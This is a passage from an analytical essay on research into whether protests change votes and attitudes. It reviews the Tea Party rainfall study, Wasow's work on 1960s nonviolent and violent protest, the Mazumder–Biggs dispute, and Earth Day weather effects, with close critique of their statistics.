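| Conservative score of House member, 2010 | 4.3 points of 100 | 1.3 | 41.5 |
| Democratic incumbents retiring | 9.4 points | 3.4 | 4.7 percent |

### Organisers, donors and newspapers

By 2010 about 150,000 people had profiles on the websites of the five main Tea Party organisations. Most led local chapters, so Madestam and colleagues used the profiles as a rough count of organisers. Dry counties had 13 percent more organisers, relative to the average. That is about one extra organiser for every eleven extra protesters in 2009.

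The movement held rallies again on Tax Day 2010. Turnout was much lower nearly everywhere, but each extra protester in 2009 was associated with about 0.8 extra protesters a year later (standard error 0.28). Attendance counts can't show whether the same people came back or stayed away and got others to go.

The donations went to the fund-raising arm of one group, the Tea Party Express. Residents of dry counties gave about 14 percent more than the average over the two years, or roughly $1.70 for each extra protester (standard error $0.70). The article reports this as $1.70 *per resident* for each additional percentage point of the population protesting. That is a hundred times too high, and can't be right because the average resident gave about a cent.

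Madestam and colleagues measured press coverage by searching 255 newspapers for the phrase "Tea Party". In the week of the rallies, papers in wet areas printed about one fewer article than papers in dry areas, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. There was no clear difference in most later weeks, but the gap returned around a few events, including the Fourth of July and Tax Day 2010. Steady local coverage is therefore unlikely to have sustained the effect until the election, although bursts of coverage around protests may have helped.

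### What residents told pollsters

The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, interviewed about 1,150 people in October 2010, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Strong support for the Tea Party was 5.7 points higher in districts where Tax Day 2009 had been dry. Respondents there were also more likely to approve of Sarah Palin, a leading figure in the movement (5.7 points, standard error 2.6), to feel outraged about the state of the country (4.6 points, standard error 2.1), and to think that Americans had less freedom than in 2008 (6.5 points, standard error 2.6). Opposition to higher taxes on incomes above $250,000 and dislike of Obama were also higher in these districts, but each difference was slightly less than two standard errors.

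The pattern is consistent, but the numbers look too big. Rain kept about 0.08 percent of residents away from the rallies. If that lowered the share of residents who strongly supported the movement by 5.7 percentage points, the movement lost about 70 strong supporters for every missing protester. This comparison is rough because the attendance figures are for counties and the survey is by congressional district. The survey is also small, and the true effect on support could be as low as 0.8 points, but even that would mean ten strong supporters lost per missing protester. The survey is decent evidence that opinion moved towards the Tea Party in dry districts, but it can't reliably show how much.

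### Where 12.6 votes per protester comes from

In a county of 100,000 people, dry weather on Tax Day was associated with about 82 more protesters and, nineteen months later, about 1,040 more Republican votes, or roughly 12.7 votes per protester. The full calculation by Madestam and colleagues gives 12.59, with a standard error of 4.21. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21, so even the low end implies that a protester brought in several votes besides his own.

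The headline result uses the Republican share of votes cast. Dry counties had an advantage of 1.55 points, which divided by 0.082 gives about 19 (the published figure is 18.81, with a standard error of 7.85). An additional 0.1 percent of the population at the rally was thus associated with an additional 1.9 points of Republican vote share, though the true number could plausibly be from 0.3 to 3.4. In our county of 100,000, 0.1 percent means another 100 protesters, which is more than the rain typically kept away. A full percentage point would mean another 1,000, about six times the average turnout, and the study provides little evidence about rallies on that scale.

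Multiplying 12.59 votes per protester by the national total of 440,000 to 810,000 protesters gives 5.5 to 10.2 million votes. Republican candidates for the House won 44.8 million votes in 2010, according to Wikipedia's *2010 United States House of Representatives elections*, which takes its totals from the House Clerk. The rallies would therefore account for 12 to 23 percent of the Republican vote. The Democrats won 39.0 million votes, so without the rallies the parties would have nearly tied at the lower estimate. At the higher estimate, the Republicans would have lost the popular vote by more than four million in a year when they gained 64 seats.

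The 10 million figure mixes two attendance counts. The multiplier of 12.59 votes per protester uses the average of the three sources, while the 810,000 protesters come from the highest. With the highest counts, rain kept away 0.170 percent of residents rather than 0.082 percent, so the same 1.04 points of Republican votes works out at about six votes per protester, or about 5 million votes in total. Using the average counts throughout also gives about 5 million.

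Madestam and colleagues' own national estimate is 3.2 to 5.8 million votes. They say in a footnote that they multiplied total attendance by 12.59, but their range implies about 7.2 votes per protester. They don't explain the discrepancy.

Even 5 million is too high to rely on, because 12.59 is an average only for people who would attend on a dry day but not a wet one, in places with many such people. These fair-weather protesters may be the persuasive moderates mentioned earlier. The figure doesn't measure the effect of committed activists who would have come in a downpour. Rain also cancelled the rally entirely in some counties. If a town's first rally is what gets a local group started, losing it may do far more damage than losing 80 people from a big crowd in Atlanta, but the calculation averages the two.

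The data support a more modest estimate. About 204 million people lived in the dry counties. If it had rained there too, and the Republicans had lost votes equal to 1.04 percent of residents, the party would have had about 2.1 million fewer votes, or 5 percent of its total. This estimate makes the kind of comparison the study observed, between a wet Tax Day and a dry one. It still leaves out any effect of national television coverage.

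### Turnout or conversion

Almost all of the Republican gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise not have voted. Converting Democratic voters would have lowered Democratic votes as a share of residents, but that share was 0.14 points higher in the dry counties, with a standard error of 0.35. The best estimate is therefore that conversion explains none of the Republicans' 1.04-point gain. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the Democrats lost about 0.55 points, and conversion could explain about half of the gain.

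The result for vote share fits this too. In a county of 100,000 people with 14,970 Republican votes and 12,760 Democratic ones, Republicans have 54.0 percent of the two-party vote. A wet Tax Day would remove 1,040 Republican votes and 140 Democratic ones, lowering the Republican share to 52.5 percent. This drop of 1.5 points almost exactly matches the one in the data, and it occurs without any voter switching parties.

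But Madestam and colleagues also conclude, citing the survey, that the rallies influenced political views. The two findings are compatible, because an independent who had never voted in a midterm might have come to agree with the Tea Party and then voted. County returns would not distinguish her from a lifelong Republican who turned out. Midterm turnout is low (votes for the two parties together came to only 28 percent of residents), so a party can gain many votes without winning over the other party's voters.

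In the same survey, people in dry districts rated their likelihood of voting 6.7 points higher (standard error 2.4). The actual increase in votes for the two parties was about 1.2 percent of residents, and the inclusion of children among residents explains only part of the gap. People overstate their intention to vote, and the survey may have overstated the effect on opinion as well. The election returns are better evidence than the survey, and they suggest that the effect came through turnout.

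### Votes in Congress and early retirements

The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, picks about two dozen House votes each year and scores every member from 0 to 100 on how often they took the conservative side. Members from dry districts scored 1.9 points higher in 2009 and 4.3 points higher in 2010. One vote was worth about 4.2 points in 2010, so the effect that year was about one extra conservative vote per member. For comparison, the average Republican scored about 85 points higher than the average Democrat.

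These members had won their seats before the rallies, so the result can't come from the Republican gains of November 2010. It suggests that sitting politicians shifted a little in response to the movement. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bills would have passed anyway, and they don't show that the movement changed any legislation.

The finding on retirements is less reliable. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were 9.4 points more likely to retire before the 2010 election, while Republican incumbents showed no clear difference. But only 12 of the 256 Democrats (4.7 percent) retired. The difference is twice the overall retirement rate, and a few individual circumstances, such as an illness or a run for the Senate, could change it substantially.

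### Building a movement or informing politicians

Madestam and colleagues argue that the rallies worked mainly by building local organisation. In Lohmann's rival account, a crowd only informs politicians. On that account, if newspapers reported only the big rallies, representatives from dry districts might at first have learned something that those from wet districts didn't, but the gap between the two groups should have closed as other information arrived.

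The estimated gap in conservative voting grew from 1.9 points in 2009 to 4.3 in 2010. Among members who cast all of the scored votes, it went from 2.8 (standard error 1.0) to 3.2 (standard error 1.4). With standard errors this large, the true gap could have shrunk by a point or more. The two years' scores are also based on different bills. The test is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, but its results don't support the idea that the rallies only passed on information.

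The survey results are harder to reconcile with that idea, because voters don't change their views just because a politician learns about them. A more general version of Lohmann's account could still explain the results, since voters can learn from a crowd too. Someone who has been complaining alone about taxes may speak up after seeing 800 people at a rally who agree.

The direct evidence for organisation is better. Dry weather in April 2009 left a county with bigger rallies a year later, and with more organisers and donors who could carry the effect of the first rallies through to the election. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed Tea Party activists for a 2011 book that Madestam and colleagues cite, and found that most of them first got involved on Tax Day. Strangers who met at a rally often started a local group together. The groups later put less effort into protests and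 more into meetings, fund-raising and campaigning for candidates.

The estimates imply about 135 additional Republican votes for each additional organiser. That is a lot for one person, though perhaps possible over a year and a half of phone calls and door-knocking. The online profiles also leave out many volunteers who never signed up on a national website, so the number of votes per active member was probably lower.

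Persuasion among friends, pressure from an organised group on candidates, and the habit of taking part could each explain some of the results. Madestam and colleagues say their data can't fully separate these explanations. Habit can explain why people came back in 2010, but not how one protester could produce a dozen votes.

### Ten storms or 2,758 counties

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, criticised the study in a blog post, *When do protests affect policy?*. He finds the mechanism plausible and thinks protests work mainly by drawing potential supporters into politics. But because weather systems cover whole regions, he considers the study "more of an N=5 or N=10 thing than N=2758". He also calls it a bank shot, meaning that the reasoning passes through so many steps, from rain to crowd to organisation to votes, that a small problem in any of them could spoil it.

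His readers argued at length about this number. Daniel looked at the study's map of unexpected rain, saw patterns 500 to 1,000 miles across, and estimated that there were 4 to 16 independent observations. He later said he could be persuaded that there were 48. Carlos replied with rainfall records from Alabama, Florida and Georgia. For weather stations 50 to 150 kilometres apart, the correlation between whether it rained at one and whether it rained at the other on a given April day was only about 0.5. If that holds elsewhere, nearby counties often get different weather, and the sample is equivalent to many more than ten independent observations.

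A third reader, Chris, defended the study by saying that Madestam and colleagues had already dealt with the problem. He was partly right. They calculated standard errors that allow for similarity between counties in the same state, then recalculated them to allow for similarity across state lines, and most results held up. But Chris was wrong to say that they compared counties only within states. Their main estimates adjust for four large regions of the country, so a storm over the eastern half of the South leads to a comparison of, say, Georgia with Texas. If Georgia had a more popular Republican candidate for governor in 2010, the difference in turnout would look like an effect of the weather. When Madestam and colleagues adjusted for nine smaller divisions instead, the estimates became noisier and some lost significance.

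The placebo tests are a better guide than these guesses about the sample size. Madestam and colleagues took the 627 placebo dates from the Aprils of 1980 to 2008, when storms were just as large as in 2009.

| Outcome | Placebo dates with a larger effect in either direction |
|---|---|
| Attendance at the 2009 rally | 1.0 percent |
| Organisers, 2010 | 4.8 percent |
| Attendance at the 2010 rally | 9.1 percent |
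| Republican share of the vote, 2010 | 9.1 percent |
| Conservative score, 2010 | 9.1 percent |
| Average of all outcomes | 2.9 percent |

Based on the published standard error, chance would produce an effect this large on Republican vote share 2 to 3 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent based on the placebo dates. So Gelman is right that the published standard errors make the result look more certain than it is. But a true standard error about a third larger than the published one would explain the difference. If the study contained only as much information as ten independent observations, the published standard errors would probably understate the uncertainty by much more.

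Madestam and colleagues put more weight on the placebo dates that matched their effect in the same direction, which make up 3.7 percent for vote share. This is reasonable because they had predicted the direction. They also note that nearly everything they measured moved the way they expected. On the average of all outcomes, no placebo date matched the real one in the predicted direction, and the 2.9 percent in the table all had larger effects in the opposite direction. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any single row, including the well-known result on votes.

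Some results also depend on choices about the data. Without the adjustments for demographics or region, the effect on county vote share is significant only at the 10 percent level or not at all. Using only weather stations within ten miles of the centre of each county or district barely changes the county results, but the effects on survey opinion and on the 2009 conservative scores get smaller and lose significance. Raising the threshold for a wet day from 0.1 to 0.35 inch leaves most of the effects the same size or makes them larger, as we would expect if heavier rain kept more people at home.

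A conventional study that matches similar cities and adjusts for their differences seems less trustworthy for this question than one based on rain, though Gelman says he would trust it more. As Chris points out, matching can't remove differences in how angry residents already were. Matching works better for comparing rainy and dry counties, because residents' anger doesn't affect the weather. Madestam and colleagues matched each rainy county with the four most similar dry ones, and the effects were as large as before or larger.

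They worry most about the exclusion restriction, the assumption that rain affected votes only by changing attendance. If rain also spoiled the rallies for those who came, or kept reporters away, then the estimate of 12.59 votes per protester is too high. They interpret the drop in newspaper coverage as a response to smaller crowds, which would make coverage one of the ways attendance affected votes. The comparison of wet and dry counties holds either way, so a dry afternoon in April 2009 probably did bring the Republicans more votes in November 2010, even if we can't say how many each protester added.

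## Black-led protest and white votes in the 1960s

The 1960s allow a comparison of peaceful and violent protest, which the Tea Party rallies can't provide because they were peaceful. Black Americans held many peaceful marches and sit-ins in those years, while more than 750 Black-led protests escalated to violence. In a 2020 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Omar Wasow, a political scientist then at Princeton, estimated how each kind of protest affected white voters.

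Wasow set out to explain sharp swings in opinion polls. When pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 5 percent said civil rights in December 1962. By mid-1963, 48 percent did, and the figure then fell almost as quickly. Answers about crime and riots, which Wasow groups as "social control", stayed in single digits until the mid-to-late 1960s and reached 41 percent in August 1967. Barry Goldwater campaigned on law and order in 1964 and lost heavily to Lyndon Johnson, but Richard Nixon won with a similar message in 1968. The polls moved little in the run-up to presidential elections, which is puzzling if, as many political scientists believe, politicians lead opinion on such questions.

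### Rights or riots

Wasow explains this with a theory he calls agenda seeding. In an interview with Grossmann (2020), *Racial Protest, Violence, and Backlash*, he said that almost nobody sees a protest in person, so protests reach the public mainly through the media. Disruption attracts reporters, and the protesters' tactics influence whether the story is about rights or disorder. The coverage then moves politicians and undecided voters towards or away from the party that the protesters' group supports.

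In this theory, the protesters' behavior determines what the story is about, and police violence makes it bigger. The press runs a small story about rights if the police leave peaceful marchers alone and a large one if the police beat them. Once protesters throw bricks, the story is about a riot, however the police behave.

Civil rights leaders planned with this in mind. They chose Birmingham and Selma, in Alabama, partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of the cameras. They often scheduled marches for the morning, which left time to fly the film to New York for the evening news. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief held his officers back, and in July 1962 people in a crowd threw bricks and bottles at them. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page. Martin Luther King called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

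### Who counted as exposed

Wasow took his data on nonviolent protests from the Dynamics of Collective Action dataset, a large record of American protests that researchers coded from the *New York Times*. For violent protests, he also used a list Carter published in 1986. It covers Black-led protests between 1964 and 1971 with at least 30 participants and a detectable level of injury or property damage.

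A county counted as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants (or, in Carter's list, ten arrests) took place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. Wasow chose 100 miles to approximate the reach of local news, since unrest in Newark could be reported in Philadelphia newspapers, about 85 miles away. The rule treats exposure as all or nothing, so one sit-in by a dozen students counts as much as two years of mass marches.

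Wasow measures the Democratic share of the presidential vote in each county. County returns don't separate votes by race, so a change in a mixed county might come from Black residents. He therefore ran many of the comparisons only on counties that were at least 90 percent white, where nearly any sizeable shift has to involve white voters.

To study the steps between protest and votes, he collected about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, published from 1960 to 1972. He left out the *New York Times* because it was the source of the protest data. He also used about 400,000 pages of the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates, and the polls on the most important problem.

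### The effect on votes

Wasow estimated the effect on votes in three ways.

| Comparison | Kind of protest | Change in Democratic share |
|---|---|---|
| The same counties in 1964, 1968 and 1972 | Nonviolent | +1.6 points |
| The same counties in 1964, 1968 and 1972 | Violent | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Exposed and unexposed counties in 1968 | Violent, April 1968 | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Counties with more and less rain in April 1968 | Violent, April 1968 | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

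The results in the top two rows come from panel models, which adjust for the previous election's result and for traits such as income, unemployment and urban population. Wasow ran 15 versions, including some on matched counties and some that allow for similarity between neighbouring counties. The results were highly significant in all 15.

No natural experiment supports the estimate for nonviolent protest. Organisers chose where to march, and they may have favoured places where white opinion was already becoming more sympathetic. County baselines don't remove such a local trend. The evidence that nonviolent protest won votes is therefore weaker than the evidence that violent protest lost them.

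The panel models' estimates may also reflect national swings in the vote, because the equation in Wasow's article has a baseline for each county but none for each election. Across the country, the Democratic share fell from 61 percent in 1964 to 43 percent in 1968 and 38 percent in 1972. A county that followed the nation was therefore about 6 points less Democratic in 1968 than on average in the other two elections. If that county was near violent protest only before the 1968 election, the estimated effect of violence could include this dip. Wasow's adjustment for the previous result would absorb some of it, though it's unclear how much. The equation also includes only one kind of protest at a time, while many counties must have been near both kinds.

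The April 1968 estimates compare counties within a single election, so the national swing between elections does not affect them. King's assassination on 4 April set off 137 violent protests across the country. Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a violent protest with the rest, adjusting for the 1964 vote and the same traits as before, with a separate term for the South. In November, Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, did 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points worse in the counties near a violent protest.

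### Rain in the week after the assassination

Riots still didn't break out at random, so Wasow followed the economists Collins and Margo in using something closer to random: rain, which keeps rioters at home as it does marchers. He measured average rainfall within 50 miles of each county in the week after the assassination, when about 95 percent of the violent protests took place. He used rainfall to predict which counties had a riot nearby, then used those predictions to estimate how riots affected the vote. In nearly all-white counties, a violent protest within 100 miles lowered Humphrey's share by an estimated 5.6 or 7.9 points, depending on whether he weighted the counties to make them more comparable.

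As a placebo test, Wasow repeated the analysis with rain from 1 to 3 April, before the assassination, and from 11 to 30 April, when only about 5 percent of the protests took place. Neither period gave a significant result. He told Grossmann that the effect almost certainly came through the violent protests, unless someone has a better explanation for why rain in that one week was linked to votes in November.

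The placebo test is weaker than it looks because Wasow put the placebo rain through the same two-step calculation. The first step, which predicts protest from rain, is probably very weak on those days, so the estimate would usually be insignificant even if the rain were linked to the vote. It would have been more informative to compare placebo rain directly with votes, or to use many placebo dates, as the Tea Party study did.

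The rainfall estimates are also three to five times as large as those from ordinary regressions. Lal and colleagues found gaps like this throughout political science. The rainfall estimates could still be right. Riots may have broken out near big cities whose white suburbs were becoming more Democratic for other reasons, in which case ordinary regressions would understate how much the riots hurt Democrats.

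But rain could also have made the riots that did break out smaller. Suppose rain lowered a county's chance of having a riot nearby by 10 percentage points, and the Democrats did 0.6 points better in wet counties. The estimated effect would be 0.6 ÷ (−0.10), or −6 points per riot. If half of the Democrats' advantage in wet counties came from riots that went ahead with less burning and looting, the effect of having a riot at all would be only −3 points. Wasow's measure can't separate the two effects because it records whether a riot occurred nearby, not how bad it was.

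A third possible explanation for the gap is that the rainfall estimates measure the effect only of riots that rain could prevent. Those riots would then have to be the ones that lost the Democrats the most votes. The opposite seems more likely, since the worst riots were probably the hardest for rain to stop. The smaller estimates are a safer guide to the size of the effect, provided that Wasow's adjustments removed the other important differences between counties.

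### A hundred miles in every direction

A circle with a radius of 100 miles covers about 31,400 square miles, roughly the area of South Carolina. Most people inside it were too far from a riot to smell smoke. Wasow gave Grossmann the example of Princeton, which is eight miles from Trenton, where buildings burned, and suspected that this affected voters in a "visceral" way. That is plausible at eight miles but much less so at 90, where people learned about a riot from the news. If many counties near the edge of the circle had no more exposure than those just outside it, the true effect close to a riot would be larger than the estimates.

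The larger worry is that such big circles sort counties by region. A few riots could make most of the north-eastern coast count as exposed, and the comparison group would then be thinly populated places far from any big city. The regressions for April 1968 distinguish the South from the rest of the country but make no finer regional distinction. If white voters around the Great Lakes turned against the Democrats over crime or the Vietnam War more sharply than voters on the Great Plains did, the difference would look like an effect of riots.

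Matching reduces this problem only a little. In the panel analysis, Wasow matched counties on population, urbanisation, the shares of Black and foreign-born residents, and whether they were in the Deep South, so a county in Ohio could still be matched with one in Oregon. His spatial models allow for similarity between neighbouring counties when calculating uncertainty, but they don't remove region-wide political trends.

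The rainfall evidence is a better answer to this objection, but it covers only one week in April 1968, so Gelman's complaint about the small number of storms in the Tea Party study applies here at least as strongly. Together, the estimates make it fairly likely that violent protests lost the Democrats some white votes in 1968, but how many is very uncertain.

### Did protest come before the headlines?

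Wasow also tested whether protests came before changes in news coverage and congressional speech or followed them. He used Granger causality tests, which check whether yesterday's protests improve a forecast of today's headlines that already uses yesterday's headlines. Nonviolent protest improved forecasts of headlines and congressional speech about civil rights. In monthly data, it also improved forecasts of public concern about civil rights. Violent protest improved forecasts of headlines and congressional speech about riots.

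He then ran 18 placebo tests that mismatched protests and headlines, checking for instance whether nonviolent protest predicted headlines about riots. Only one was significant, about what chance would produce. So the news didn't simply become more political in every way whenever protest increased.

However, violent protest did not improve forecasts of public concern about social control, which is the link between riots and votes in Wasow's theory. He suggests that violent protest and concern moved together too closely for monthly data to separate them. The polls were also irregular, with none on social control between January and July 1968, so they did not capture the reaction to the April riots.

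Wasow finds the seasonal pattern more persuasive. Public concern about crime and riots rose each summer and fell each winter, as the riots did, and he told Grossmann that racism can't explain this pattern because racism isn't seasonal. But street crime also tends to rise in summer, and his measure combines concern about crime with concern about riots.

A forecast doesn't establish a cause either. Organisers may time a march for the week before a debate in Congress, and the march will then predict speeches that would have happened anyway. A headline containing the word "riot" on the morning after a riot shows only that newspapers reported it. The influence also ran the other way, because congressional speech and news coverage helped to predict the later trends. In March 1968, a month before the assassination, Congress was already discussing an anti-riot bill from President Johnson.

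Wasow analysed 3,213 newspaper articles about 500 randomly chosen Black-led protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests as in coverage of violent ones, while "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of violent ones. Some of this difference reflects the events themselves, since reporters write "shot" when someone has fired a gun. It is more useful to take police behaviour into account as well. Articles still used the vocabulary of rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and they used the vocabulary of riots when protesters were violent and the police restrained.

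According to PRI (2020), the *New York Times* gave a protest with violence on both sides almost three times as much coverage, on average, as one with no violence. Activists who want publicity face a trade-off, because the tactics that draw the most coverage also make it less favorable to them. Some experiments also find that extreme tactics reduce support. But Wasow had no county-level record of what people read or watched in the 1960s, so he couldn't test whether the coverage changed their votes.

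### Could Humphrey have won?

Nixon beat Humphrey narrowly, and Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times to estimate the result without the violence of April 1968. In each simulation, he moved an average of 1.96 percentage points of the vote from Nixon to Humphrey in every exposed county. Humphrey won 7,519 of the simulations, or about 75 percent, and gained an average of 763,000 votes. In the most common result, Humphrey carried five more states (Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio). Their 84 electoral votes would have given him 275, and he needed 270 to win.

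In that result, Humphrey needed all four of the larger states for a majority. Without Missouri's 12 electoral votes, for example, he would have had 263. Nixon wouldn't have had a majority either, because George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate, had won the Deep South. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president.

The simulation also assumes that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon. Moving a vote from Nixon to Humphrey narrows the gap between them by two. If the riots had driven some Democrats to vote for Wallace or stay home, winning each of them back would narrow it by only one. Wasow argues, reasonably, that segregationists in the Deep South would never have chosen Humphrey, but Wallace also won votes in the northern states that decided the election.

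The 75 percent figure understates the uncertainty. Wasow let the size of the effect vary around 1.96 points with a standard deviation of 0.25, so it could plausibly be about 25 percent larger or smaller. Yet in 95 percent of the simulations Humphrey gained between 725,000 and 802,000 votes, which is only about 5 percent either way. That would happen if the simulation drew a separate error for each county, so that high draws in some counties cancelled low ones in others. But if 1.96 is too high, it is probably too high everywhere. An effect of 1.6 points, at the bottom of the range from Wasow's regressions, would reduce Humphrey's average gain to about 620,000 votes.

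The most important limitation is that the simulation represents a world in which King was not killed and the 137 violent protests never happened, but changes only the votes near the riots. Wasow's estimate compares places with and without a riot nearby, all after King's assassination, so it can't show how his death itself affected voters or what he would have done between April and November. The simulation is best read as showing that an effect of about 2 points was big enough to matter in a close election.

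### Robinson's objection

In the *Current Affairs* essay *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?*, Nathan Robinson accepts Wasow's numbers for the sake of argument but attacks his framing. He objects, among other things, that the study judges protest by whether it helped Humphrey. By 1968 Humphrey was a leading defender of the Vietnam War, and he had posed arm in arm with Lester Maddox, the segregationist governor of Georgia. His campaign manager said that after the party convention in Chicago the campaign had no money and was 15 points behind. Robinson doubts that people in the streets of Detroit or Washington were aiming for a Humphrey presidency.

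He also points to other results, such as the Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1968 a week after King's death. Some research finds that social spending rose after riots, and a participant in the 1967 Detroit uprising remembered a new sense of solidarity and a feeling that white people had at last begun to listen.

In his interview with Grossmann, Wasow responds to the point about Humphrey by arguing that the election decided which coalition would govern. Humphrey had been the lead author of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nixon's victory showed Republicans that law and order could win nationally, and they built on it for the next half century. On housing, Wasow accepts that the riots may have created urgency, but says that sympathy for King could have had the same effect and that the 1968 act also contained anti-riot measures. The major laws of 1964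 and 1965, by contrast, followed largely nonviolent campaigns.

Robinson's point about other outcomes still holds after this reply, since a riot could lead to a loss in a presidential election and still bring money to a city. Wasow himself suggests that violent and nonviolent protest may both bring concessions, but that violence also greatly increases the risk of lasting repression.

Robinson's second objection is that nobody chooses riots as a tactic. After Martin Luther King, the country's best-known advocate of nonviolence, was murdered, people went into the streets in grief and anger, and nobody had first weighed the effect on voters. If so, Wasow's result shows what effect the riots had but not how organisers could have prevented them. Still, leaders sometimes had a choice, as King did when he called off the protests in Albany.

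Robinson's last objection is about blame. He argues that a study of how rioters' behaviour affected an election focuses on the rioters and leaves out the causes of the riots, and he would rather ask why conditions were so bad that people rioted. Wasow answered that a story in which only white people's decisions matter denies Black Americans any agency, and that critics who treat prejudice as fixed ignore the evidence that protest changed white opinion. Robinson agrees that protest can change white opinion. Much of their dispute is about who will use the research, since Wasow is thinking of activists choosing tactics and Robinson worries about commentators looking for someone to blame. Robinson's objection doesn't affect the estimates, but it is a good reason not to treat them as an explanation of why Nixon won.

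### From 1968 to now

Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Wasow's study was one of the first to try to identify the causal effect of the unrest nationwide. But he warned against applying the result to the present. The riots took place near the peak of twentieth-century racial tension, while neighbourhoods were changing fast and segregation was growing, and they caused far more destruction than recent protests have.

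Wasow is cautious too. He told Grossmann that activists in the 1960s needed the television networks and the big newspapers to show up, whereas now anyone with a phone can record police violence. He also said that most white voters in 1968 placed Nixon between Humphrey and Wallace on how to respond to unrest. A backlash may therefore help a candidate who seems moderate more than one who seems to enjoy confrontation.

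The amount of violence may also matter. Wasow's estimates come from years with hundreds of violent protests, and he says that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a few people broke windows at an otherwise peaceful march.

### Attitudes half a century later

The political scientist Mazumder claimed in 2018 that the civil rights movement still affected white people's attitudes four or five decades later. He compared counties where the *New York Times* had reported a civil rights protest between 1960 and 1965 with other counties. In surveys from 2006 to 2011, white residents of the protest counties were more likely to be Democrats and to support affirmative action (programmes that favour disadvantaged groups in jobs and university places), and they expressed less resentment towards Black people. The difference in support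 for affirmative action was 2 percentage points after adjustments.

Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020) objected in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?* that Mazumder had left out college education. Students were central to the movement. By 1973, 14 percent of college graduates had taken part in a civil rights demonstration, compared with 3 percent of people who never went to college. After adjusting for other factors, a county with 100 students in 1960 had a 6 percent chance of a reported protest, compared with 62 percent for a county with 25,000 students. Graduates also hold more liberal views on race. A university town might therefore have had protests in 1963 and liberal residents in 2010 without the protests having made the residents more liberal.

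Biggs and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates and the number of students in 1960, along with several other traits, most of them from Mazumder's own data. The difference in support for affirmative action fell from 2.0 to 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.7. They tested three outcomes against three measures of protest, and only one of the nine results remained statistically significant, which was that white people expressed less racial resentment where the newspaper had reported more protests.

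Protest may still have had a small lasting effect, but the data can't reliably separate it from the influence of colleges. The 95 percent confidence interval for affirmative action runs from about −0.3 to 2.5 points, which includes Mazumder's original estimate. Biggs and colleagues also ran 486 versions of the model with different sets of control variables, and the estimated effect of protest was positive in every one but never significant.

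Mazumder had used a sensitivity test to argue that a missing variable was unlikely to overturn his result, because it would have to explain more than twice as much of the variation in racial resentment as predictors such as income and urban population did. But that condition was easy to meet, because his five main predictors together explained only 0.6 percent of the variation. The share of graduates alone explained 5.1 percent.

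The protest records are also incomplete. Of 64 southern counties known to have had sit-ins in the spring of 1960, 20 had no civil rights protests of any kind reported in the *New York Times* over the same period. Wasow's estimate for nonviolent protest uses the same newspaper record, although his 100-mile circles make a single missing protest matter less. His listed controls include high school education but not college education or the number of students. If college towns were moving towards the Democrats between 1964 and 1972, some of his 1.6-point estimate may reflect that shift rather than the effect of protest.

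Biggs and colleagues agree with Mazumder that the movement powerfully influenced white attitudes, but they doubt that its influence was strongest near the protests. The organizers of many Southern protests aimed to provoke violence that would shock people hundreds of miles away and force the federal government to act. If that worked, a white family in Nebraska who watched the beatings at Selma on television may have changed their minds more than a white family in Selma, and comparing counties near the protests with distant ones would miss that change.

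## Earth Day, the Women's March and Black Lives Matter

In Mazumder's comparison, the effect of protests was hard to separate from the effect of colleges, because the counties with protests also had colleges. Using rain on the day of a protest can help avoid this problem, since rain is no more likely in college towns than elsewhere. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, used rain to look for effects that lasted ten or twenty years. Two other pairs of researchers have used weather to study the Women's March of 2017 and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020.

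### Rain on the first Earth Day

Gaylord Nelson, a US senator, conceived Earth Day to force the environment into national politics. On 22 April 1970, between 20 and 25 million people took part, or about one American in ten. Some marched, but many picked up litter, planted trees or listened to lectures. In Albion, Michigan, students cleaned up a stretch of river that later became a park, and the city then opened a recycling centre. Walt Pomeroy, the student who led the clean-up, spent his career in environmental organisations.

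Albion shows how a single day could matter for decades, but an unusually environmentally minded town might have done all this without Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy therefore compared places by how far their rainfall on the first Earth Day was above or below normal for the date. Few places celebrated Earth Day again until 1990, so later Earth Days are unlikely to explain differences that appear before then. If the rain had a lasting effect, something local must have sustained it, such as a park, an activist or a memory from school.

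The data on attitudes come from the General Social Survey, a national poll that asked between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. Among respondents who had been under 20 on Earth Day, 74 percent said too little. An extra 4 millimetres of rain that day, roughly one standard deviation, lowered this figure by about 3.4 percentage points (standard error 1.3). Rain on the days just before and after had no such effect.

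The evidence for everyone else is weak. Across all ages the drop was 1.8 points (standard error 1.1), but it became a rise of 0.5 points (standard error 0.9) when Hungerman and Moorthy adjusted for region and more local traits. With the same adjustment, the under-20s still showed a drop of 2.9 points. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that children took part in Earth Day at school, in events that rain could spoil, while many adults watched it on television. That is reasonable, since the organisers had chosen the date with students in mind. Still, an effect that appears in one age group but not in the whole sample deserves some suspicion. The survey also records where people lived when interviewed, so anyone who had moved since 1970 was matched to the wrong rainfall, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

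Hungerman and Moorthy also examined carbon monoxide, which comes largely from local traffic. In counties with monitors, the same 4 millimetres of rain was associated with carbon monoxide levels about 0.1 parts per million higher over the next two decades, compared with an average of 1.8. Four other pollutants showed no clear link, which the researchers had expected because those pollutants can drift in from hundreds of miles away. But even if rain affected none of the five, at least one would appear statistically significant by chance about a fifth of the time.

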